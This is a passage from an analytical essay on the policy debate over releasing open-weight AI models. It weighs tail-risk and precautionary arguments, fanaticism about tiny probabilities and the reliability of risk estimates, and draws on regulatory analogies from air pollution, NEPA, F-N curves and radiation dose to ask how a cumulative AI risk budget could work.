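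Tail-risk arguments single out ruin because nobody can recover from it. If each exposure has a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n independent exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With p at one in 10,000, a thousand exposures carry a 9.5% chance of ruin. With p at one in ten billion, even a million exposures carry only a 0.01% chance. So repetition is a reason to worry about small risks, but it doesn't make every conceivable risk important within a realistic number of model releases.

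On present evidence, open weights meet only some of these conditions. A contagious virus can spread worldwide, but anthrax cannot, and hacking a company usually does only local harm. Even the epidemic Righetti assumes, which kills 2.5 million people, would be a terrible disaster but would not ruin humanity. To invoke the principle, a critic would need evidence that a release could contribute to human extinction, either through a far worse pathogen or through AI takeover. Such evidence might count equally against training the same model in secret. It also isn't enough that published weights can't be recalled, because that is true of harmless models too.

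People also disagree about when these narrower conditions hold. Read and Burnham's *Risky Business* discusses a Philippine Supreme Court decision that used the precautionary principle against genetically modified crops. Some scientists called the decision "anti-science", while its defenders cited recent work on the principle. Limiting precaution to ruin narrows the argument, but it can move the dispute to whether ruin is a realistic outcome.

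### Pascal's mugging and tiny probabilities

The puzzle known as Pascal's mugging appears in a short 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for an enormous reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the mugger is lying, but the mugger can always promise more. If Pascal goes by expected value and sets no limit on how much a reward can be worth, some promise will be large enough to make him hand over his wallet.

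A critic of open weights can make the same move by claiming higher stakes whenever somebody doubts the probability. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. If a release has a one in ten billion chance of causing it, the expected loss is 0.8 deaths. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is 800,000 deaths. An expected loss of 0.8 deaths is a poor reason to withhold a useful model, while 800,000 is a very strong one. The numbered argument applies equally to both cases because its first premise is true in both.

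If only people now alive count, the expected loss in the first case is small enough to dismiss without a special rule for tiny probabilities. The problem returns if the analyst also counts the people who would never be born because of extinction. With an invented figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, a one-in-ten-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of a million lives, which is more than the expected loss in the second case when only people now alive count. When tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes dominate in this way, philosophers call it "fanaticism".

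One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Monton's *How to avoid maximizing expected utility* (2019) defends this view, often called Nicolausian discounting. The result depends heavily on the threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating a chance of one in 10,000 as negligible, which would mean ignoring both the 800,000 expected deaths and the 0.8.

The effect of a threshold also depends on how analysts group events. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and each of 1,000 releases has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe. An analyst who judges the releases one at a time ignores all of them, even though their combined chance of causing a catastrophe is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the threshold. More generally, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities either still produces fanatical verdicts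 or leads to cyclic preferences, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

A 99% chance that ten people die seems worse than the certain death of one, and an about 98% chance that 100 people die seems worse again. If each step multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the deaths by ten, the probability falls to one in ten billion after about 2,300 steps, yet each prospect seems worse than the one before. Anyone who dismisses the last prospect must reject one of the steps or deny that "worse than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call theories that reject a step "timid" and those that accept every step and the conclusion "reckless".

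Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. People who reject it must turn down some attractive trade-offs, and their rankings of options may depend on events that their choice can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. Harris's *Summary* illustrates what accepting it can mean. A donor with £1,500 could buy mosquito nets, which would probably save a life, or fund computer simulations of brains, a project that is probably impossible but could allow valuable life to continue almost without limit. A fanatic would fund the simulations if that had the higher expected value.

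Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* objects that fanatics would in practice spend all their effort chasing tiny chances of infinite value. He doubts that these chances cancel out, as the reply about many gods supposes. If he is right, fanaticism would be almost useless for deciding whether to release a model. Release might slightly raise the chance of extinction by helping attackers or slightly lower it by helping safety researchers, and a fanatic would have to act on whichever effect was larger, even though nobody can measure the difference.

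The guest essay *Expected Value Fanaticism* surveys other responses, including a ceiling on how much any outcome can matter. The debate about open weights doesn't require choosing among them, because the most important disagreement is about the evidence for the probability. Greenblatt puts the added annual chance of a pandemic from open-weight models at somewhat more than one in a thousand. If he is roughly right, the potential deaths matter under almost any theory, but if his estimate is a million times too high, they hardly matter even under expected value reasoning.

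### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on the available estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways to justify such an estimate. The first is to use records of similar events, as insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and observations of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

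They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, with the middle half of the experts between 0.25% and 12%. The median among experienced forecasters was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave a figure close to zero. For a population of eight billion, the two medians imply 240 million and 30 million expected deaths, so the estimate differs by more than 200 million depending on which group one believes.

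A good forecasting record on other questions doesn't show who is right about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it could take about 100 million forecasts to tell which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

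This calculation somewhat understates how easily forecasts of rare events in general can be tested, because only one in a hundred of its questions is about an event with a probability below 1%. A test with 1,000 independent questions about very rare events would expose the second forecaster much sooner. A forecaster who gives each event a 1% chance expects about ten to happen, and would look badly wrong if none did. Such tests may be possible for outbreaks or terrorist plots, but not for extinction.

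The objection is therefore weaker when applied to epidemics. Past epidemics, laboratory trials and records of terrorists' attempts provide some evidence, though the estimates still vary enormously. Kapoor and Narayanan are writing about extinction, and an argument for limits on open weights doesn't have to rely on the risk of extinction.

They also make a political argument, using limits on open models as their example. Such limits harm people who benefit from the models, and a government should need more than a guess to justify that harm. They place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, which is the reverse of the Wingspread rule. This argument counts against government limits much more than against a developer's decision to withhold a model, which doesn't use the power of the state. They also accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions.

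In a comment on the newsletter AI Snake Oil, the reader Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Kapoor and Narayanan can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that restrictions would probably make extinction more likely, as the essay claims. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Englander asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk were high.

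His reply is convincing, because a regulator who leaves catastrophe out of a calculation for lack of a reliable number has in effect set its probability at zero, which is harder to defend than a wide range. But the reply does not support a high estimate. Another reader noted that policy requires an estimate of what the intervention would change. Even a perfect forecast of extinction by 2100 would not show how much of the risk comes from open weights.

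Analysts can make some use of poor estimates by calculating the threshold, the increase in probability at which the decision would change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withholding a model does harm equivalent to 1,000 deaths a year. If the feared event is an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, withholding is worthwhile if release raises its annual probability by more than 0.04 percentage points. If the event would kill all eight billion people, the threshold is one in eight million. If the whole range of estimates lies on one side of the threshold, the analyst can decide, however wide the range is. If the range crosses the threshold, the analyst needs better evidence or a precaution that does less harm than withholding the model.

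### What restriction could cost

The 1,000 lives in that example could be far too low. Sanfilippo, the programmer who considers open weights the mildest of AI's risks, writes on antirez that slowing AI does hidden harm, because people may die of illnesses it would have helped to cure. For example, if a treatment would save an invented figure of 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by a month would mean about 8,300 more deaths. However, his point concerns AI progress as a whole. If medical researchers could do the same work with a closed model, withholding the open one might cause no delay, so an analyst should count only the benefits that depend on open release.

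A more direct harm of limiting open weights is weaker defence. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that threats spread across billions of devices require equally widespread protection, which a $200-a-month subscription to a leading closed model cannot provide. Models that run locally may be the only affordable way to detect fraudulent messages and review security logs on that scale. He notes that DARPA, the US military's research agency, released the cyber-defence systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source. If such tools prevented a large attack on hospitals or power grids, restricting them would also create a tail risk.

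But Stout does not estimate how many attacks open models would prevent, and protection on that scale may not require the most dangerous models. A small model that recognises fraudulent emails, for example, could stay public under a rule that covered only the most capable releases.

Howard sees an even larger danger in concentrated power. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the few organisations with full access to the best models could become more powerful than any state, and others would have strong reasons to steal the weights. He warns that this "may lead to the destruction of society". *Open Questions On Open Weights* raises a milder version of this worry, that people without open models could become the "serfs" of AI companies instead of free owners.

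Howard's argument has the same weakness as the one he attacks, because it cites a vast catastrophe as a reason against restriction without estimating how likely that catastrophe is. He was also writing about licences for developing models and the surveillance needed to enforce them. A delay of several months before publishing the weights would give companies a much smaller advantage than permanent exclusive access. But a narrow rule might become broader. Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, published in June 2026, warned that new American rules could ban open-source AI, even if unintentionally.

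When both choices carry a risk of catastrophe, the decision depends on the difference between those risks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a model adds a 0.003% annual chance of an attack that kills ten million people, and withholding it adds a 0.001% annual chance of an equally deadly attack that better-equipped defenders would have stopped. Publishing then adds 300 expected deaths a year and withholding adds 100. If the second probability were 0.005%, withholding would add 500 and be the more dangerous choice. Counting only the risk from publishing would favor withholding in both cases.

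Some restrictions may avoid much of this trade-off. Sanfilippo suggests leaving certain branches of science out of open models' training once models become dangerous enough in fields such as biology, and thinks the models would still be useful for many other purposes. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei also mentions research on modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. If these methods withstood attempts to retrain the models, developers could remove much of the biological danger while keeping most of the benefits, although the models would be less useful to medical researchers who need the missing knowledge.

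### What a tail-risk argument has to specify

A tail-risk argument avoids proving too much if it gives a reason to withhold a particular model that does not apply equally to search engines and biology textbooks. That requires explaining who could do what with the model that they cannot do now. Amodei partly does this when he warns about weaponised viruses, but he gives no probability.

The argument also needs a baseline probability for the catastrophe, a range for how much the release would raise it, and the evidence for that range. Righetti comes closest to this, but his estimates are for AI coaching in general, so a critic of open release would have to show how much of the increase depends on open weights. Greenblatt's estimate is for open weights but has less evidence behind it. An argument that starts with an epidemic killing millions and ends with human extinction also needs separate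 evidence for extinction, because its probability can't be inferred from that of the epidemic.

The critic has to weigh this expected harm against what would be lost by withholding the model, including any catastrophes it might have prevented, and explain why a less restrictive precaution would not be enough. AI Frontiers opposes restrictions based on speculative risks but would still accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release if necessary. A critic who wants stricter limits has to show what danger would remain after such an evaluation.

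Finally, critics who make this argument should be willing to change their conclusion in response to evidence, which the tests that Amodei proposes could supply. If they would oppose release whatever the tests found, their argument is not about that model. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered approach to releasing weights instead of a single rule for or against openness.

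## How could an assessment count totals and tails?

An assessment could count totals by measuring risk from a fixed date and including every developer's models, and count tails by setting stricter limits for larger disasters. Regulators of air pollution, industrial hazards and radiation have used such methods for decades. The methods are harder to apply to AI because no authority has power over all the developers, and because estimates of catastrophic risk are too rough to support a precise cap.

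### A fixed baseline with a budget

The United States limits how much air pollution may increase in areas where the air is clean. Its "prevention of significant deterioration" programme covers large new sources of pollution, and major changes to existing ones, in places not known to break the national air-quality standards. *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains that the national standard sets the maximum concentration of a pollutant, while the "increment" sets the maximum rise above a baseline. The increment keeps clean areas from deteriorating all the way to the national standard.

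The baseline is generally the concentration when somebody first applies for a permit affecting the area, according to the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Maintaining Good Air Quality*. Later increases in emissions use up the increment, and an EPA (2015) fact sheet states that increases beyond it "cannot be allowed". In most areas the increment for fine particles is an annual average of 4 micrograms per cubic metre. In an invented example, one power station adds 2.5 micrograms and a second adds 1. The regulator would have to refuse a third that adds 1, although it would pollute no more than the second. If an old plant closed, some of the increment would become available again.

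For AI, a regulator would choose a date and a maximum rise in the annual probability of some catastrophe, and then keep an account:

remaining budget = permitted rise − rise caused by all releases + reduction from better defences

In the earlier example with a limit of 0.2 percentage points, the third model would have to wait until defences improved. An open-weight model would use up its part of the budget for as long as people could do harm with its copies. The developer of a closed model could free some of its part by improving the model's safeguards or withdrawing it. Developers of open-weight models would therefore have a reason to pay for defences such as DNA screening.

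A running total is harder to keep for models than for power stations. The particles from two plants roughly add up, but two duplicate models that would each add 0.1 points alone add only 0.1 together, and two complementary models may add far more than 0.2. A regulator would have to estimate the joint effect of all public models. The share it assigned to each developer would then depend on the order of release, since the first of two duplicates would account for their whole effect and the second for none of it.

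Very small contributions are difficult to handle even in air pollution regulation. In 2007 EPA proposed "significant impact levels" for fine particles, below which it would treat one source's contribution as negligible. A federal appeals court struck down the resulting rule in 2013, after the agency conceded that a source below the level could still push an area over its limit if little of the allowed increase in pollution was left. An automatic exemption for AI models that add very little risk would have the same flaw.

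### Counting other people's projects

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Under a 1978 rule, agencies also had to study cumulative impacts, meaning the effects of the project added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carried them out. An agency considering a logging road, for example, had to consider the roads already in the forest and those that others were likely to build. The rule did not cap the combined effects, so an agency could find them severe and still approve the road, provided it had studied and disclosed them.

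The 1978 rule is no longer in force. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that wrote it, narrowed it in 2020 and later restored the definition of cumulative impacts, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. The council revoked all its NEPA regulations in February 2025 and made the change final on 8 January 2026 in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). The Interior Department dropped its own requirement to analyse cumulative impacts the following month. In *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*, the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law expects this to speed up most project approvals, which suggests that such studies can be slow. The Act still applies, so agencies must continue to study the effects of their projects under their own procedures.

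A developer following the old rule would have to consider the models that an attacker could already combine with the developer's, the modified versions that others would probably make, and the models that competitors were about to release. Some companies' safety policies have let them count a rival's expected model in the baseline, which makes their own contribution look smaller, whereas a cumulative assessment would add that model to the total and make the combined risk look larger.

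Such forecasts are difficult because companies keep their plans secret. But open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by months on cyber tasks, so a developer could make a reasonable guess at what will be public within a year. It would know much less about how well the new models' safeguards will work or how attackers will use them.

### Limits that tighten with severity

Safety engineers often describe a hazardous site with an F-N curve, which shows how frequently they expect accidents that kill N or more people. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph that allows larger accidents only at lower frequencies. A long-used Dutch guideline for hazardous installations set the limit at 0.001 / N² a year for accidents with ten or more deaths. The table compares it with an illustrative, less strict limit that starts at the same point but is inversely proportional to N.

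| Deaths in one accident | Dutch guideline | Gentler limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10 million years | once in 1 million years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 1 billion years | once in 10 million years |

The Dutch guideline gives large accidents more weight than a calculation of expected deaths would. Suppose the only possible accident at one plant kills ten people once in 125,000 years, and the only possible accident at another kills 100 people once in 5 million years. The first plant passes and the second fails, although the second has a quarter of the expected deaths. Whether this weighting is right depends on whether one accident that kills 100 people is worse than ten that each kill ten.

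The slope also determines how fat a tail the limit allows. If a plant's accidents followed the gentler limit exactly, their tail exponent would be 1, and expected deaths would be infinite unless something bounded the largest accident. A regulator who also wanted to limit expected deaths would need a steeper line or a separate cap.

Other industries set a single limit for the worst failures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a US aviation standard under which failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

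These numbers would not transfer directly to AI. Extended to 10,000 deaths, the Dutch guideline would allow one accident of that size in 100 billion years. Righetti's inputs imply a present chance of about 0.16% a year, or once in roughly 600 years, that a lone attacker starts an epidemic that large without AI coaching. Because the guideline covers one installation and his estimate covers the whole world, a regulator would need to choose a new limit, probably on how much AI increases the frequency.

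A limit for each model would also let risk accumulate. If a country has 1,000 installations and each is expected to have an accident that kills 100 or more people once in 10 million years, the country should expect such an accident once in 10,000 years. To control the total, the regulator would have to apply the curve to all models together.

### Adding up very small doses

Radiation experts measure a person's dose in sieverts. They can multiply the average dose by the number of people to get the collective dose, in person-sieverts. If a billion people each receive one microsievert, a millionth of a sievert, the collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, this implies about 50 deaths.

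The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations underlie most national radiation rules, advised against this calculation in 2007. The figure of 50 deaths assumes that risk stays proportional to dose all the way down to one microsievert, which is about what people receive from natural sources in four hours. The clearest evidence that radiation causes cancer comes from doses of roughly 100,000 microsieverts and above. The ICRP accepts the assumption as a cautious basis for protecting people, but considers it too uncertain for predicting deaths from trivial doses. Nobody could check the prediction either, because over a million people in a population of a billion die of cancer every year.

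The commission did not say that such doses are harmless, and it still uses collective dose to compare options, such as two ways of repairing a reactor. Its objection is that the risk per person is not known. If that risk were known to be one in 20 million, multiplying it by a billion people would be correct.

The same caution applies to tiny uplifts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong model raises novices' chance of completing a difficult laboratory task by ten percentage points. An analyst assumes that a model a thousandth as helpful raises that chance by 0.01 points, multiplies by 100,000 potential attackers, and predicts ten more successes. But if the weaker model never gets anyone past the hardest step, it adds none. The calculation is much more reliable for fraud, where researchers can observe small effects directly. If a model's messages deceive 0.02% of recipients instead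 of 0.01%, ten million messages produce 1,000 additional victims, which is a large enough difference to detect easily.

The ICRP also recommends breaking a collective dose down by who receives it, how much, when and where. An analyst of AI misuse can likewise report a separate figure for each group of attackers, as Righetti did, so readers can see whether a total rests on a few well-supported numbers or on a guess about millions of people.

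Radiation rules limit a person's total dose, so small doses still count. The ICRP limits a member of the public to 1,000 microsieverts a year from all regulated sources combined, excluding medical care, and recommends a lower constraint for any single source. A thousand sources that each gave the same person one microsievert a year would together reach the limit. For AI, the closest equivalent to the total dose is the help that one attacker can get from all public models combined, measured from a fixed date.

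### Proposals and rules for AI

The simplest reform would be to report risk against both a fixed and a moving baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* proposes only that developers say which one they use, but reporting both would take little extra work for anyone who already estimates risk in numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. An analyst who also estimated the risk just before a new release could report both the rise since the fixed baseline and the part due to the latest model.

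Developers could not track the total on their own, so several proposals involve monitoring the whole ecosystem. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of comparable closed models, monitoring modified versions of open models on public hosting sites, and sharing early warnings. These methods would reveal some kinds of misuse, but not how often people misuse copies they run at home. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that mandatory incident reporting is concentrated in the EU, and that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response.

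The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. Developers who sign it must set criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether their model's systemic risks meet them. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the Code requires a safety margin to allow for errors in testing, later improvements in capability and failures of safeguards. Developers must also explain why they released the model. They may express risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, so two companies' reports may not be comparable.

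Comparison with other models plays a narrower role in the Code than in the competitor clauses of some companies' policies. A developer can skip some work, such as independent external evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A newly released reference model must have been through the Code's own assessment, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. A rival's careless release therefore would not qualify merely because it was already public. This prevents the worst use of a moving baseline, but the Code still judges each model separately and sets no limit on their combined risk.

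The framework Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 comes closer to accounting for total risk. Its threshold depends on the model's capabilities, the people who might misuse it, the conditions of use, and how much harm society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a well-defended society but not in a poorly defended one. Because safeguards on open weights are easy to remove, the framework sets a lower capability threshold for open release than for closed deployment.

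Assessors then place the model in one of three zones. They release a green model openly, restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and suspend the release of a red one. A model is green only if modified versions with no safeguards also pose acceptable risk. Under the framework, developers should also review periodically whether the trend in capabilities calls for a different threshold, because small increases can compound. However, the framework recommends an overall judgement and sets no numerical budget. It also treats a model that only repeats existing capabilities as adding little risk, but doesn't explain what to do with such a model when the total risk is already too high.

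*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a February 2026 review led by researchers at Oxford, lists as an open problem how to measure risk so that results are comparable between models and show risk accumulating across the ecosystem. The review classifies this as a failure to apply existing ideas. It describes combining different risks into one decision as a deeper challenge, because established methods may not suit harms as different as cyberattacks, biological weapons and lost trust.

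Under one established method, a rise in one risk is acceptable if another falls by at least as much. An AI developer might then offset a higher risk of epidemics by reducing fraud, but the people protected from fraud would not be the people exposed to the epidemic. Reducing epidemic risk in another way, for instance by paying for better outbreak detection, would be easier to defend.

### Who would hold the budget?

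It is obvious who holds the budget for air pollution. The Nevada Division of Environmental Protection's *Increment Tracking* describes how the state tracks each area's increment as companies build new projects. Depending on the state, a state agency, a local agency or EPA issues the permits, and every applicant has to build its plant in an area that one of them regulates.

Developers in several countries release open-weight models, which people anywhere can download. *Beyond the Binary* notes that when one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can publish a similar one with minimal evaluation. If the United States set a budget for the whole world, foreign releases could use it up and leave none for American companies. If it counted only American releases, it could enforce the budget but not control the total. The EU could impose conditions on any company that sells in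 its market, but Europeans could still download weights published elsewhere.

Companies are also poor candidates. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that its members could commit to safety standards at least as strict as those currently common in the industry, and share enough information for others to do the same. This might slow a race to the bottom, but a standard tied to current industry practice cannot cap the total. In June 2025 the Forum members that had published safety frameworks were all American, and the Forum had no authority over developers such as DeepSeek. Many companies have not set a limit for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers on criteria that included whether they stated the maximum risk they would accept, and the scores were low. Six companies, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had promised to publish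 a framework but had not done so.

That leaves an agreement between governments, which would have to cover at least the United States and China and settle how to divide the budget. The American air programme largely works on a first-come, first-served basis, which would be dangerous for AI because it would reward companies for releasing models before they finished testing them. Equal national shares would favour countries with few developers, and an auction would favour the richest companies. The governments would also need to decide whose share of the budget to reduce when somebody modifies a released model. Tse and colleagues leave responsibility for harmful modifications open, but they advise assessing the worst version that others could make, which suggests reducing the original developer's share in advance.

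Governments could avoid dividing the budget by agreeing on a trigger. Once the combined risk from all models reached a certain level, every developer in the participating countries would face stricter tests, whichever company had caused the latest increase. This would be less precise than a budget for each developer, but it wouldn't reward companies for releasing first.

### Can anyone measure the total?

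The strongest objection to a cap is that total risk can't be measured well enough to enforce it. The middle half of the epidemic forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues ran from 0.005% to 1%, a range about five times as wide as a budget of 0.2 percentage points. Counting epidemics wouldn't settle the matter either, since a rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 0.5% means one epidemic every 200 years on average instead of every 333. A regulator could exceed the budget or ban harmless models without ever knowing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that numerical scores can hide such uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

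Regulators can cap a risk that nobody can observe directly if they have good data on its components, as they do in aviation. No manufacturer can fly an aircraft for a billion hours to check that it meets the standard, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and the ways in which failures combine. AI developers do not yet have such data. The Frontier Model Forum points out that they have no comparable record of failures and depend more on expert judgement. Attackers, unlike aircraft parts, also change their methods when a defence works.

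A safety margin would help only if estimates became narrower. Suppose a regulator permits a rise of up to 0.2 points and requires the high estimate to stay below that limit. A model with a range of 0.05 to 0.15 points would pass. If the range were 0.005 to 1 point, a two-hundredfold spread, the model would fail however small its real effect was, and so would almost every other capable model.

A limit would be more practical if it applied to something evaluators can measure repeatedly. They could keep a fixed set of laboratory and hacking tasks, test the best combination of public models on it every few months with the safeguards removed, and tighten release rules when the results passed an agreed level. This would reveal gradual increases that a comparison with the latest model misses, without requiring an estimate of deaths. But the tasks might be a poor guide to real attacks, as the Virology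 Capabilities Test may have been.

Common harms are easier to measure than epidemics that have not happened. A regulator could set a ceiling for confirmed AI-generated abuse images, or for fraud losses in cases where investigators found AI tools, and act when the total rose above it. These totals would miss many cases, and a rise might only mean that the police had looked harder, but the regulator could still compare them from year to year.
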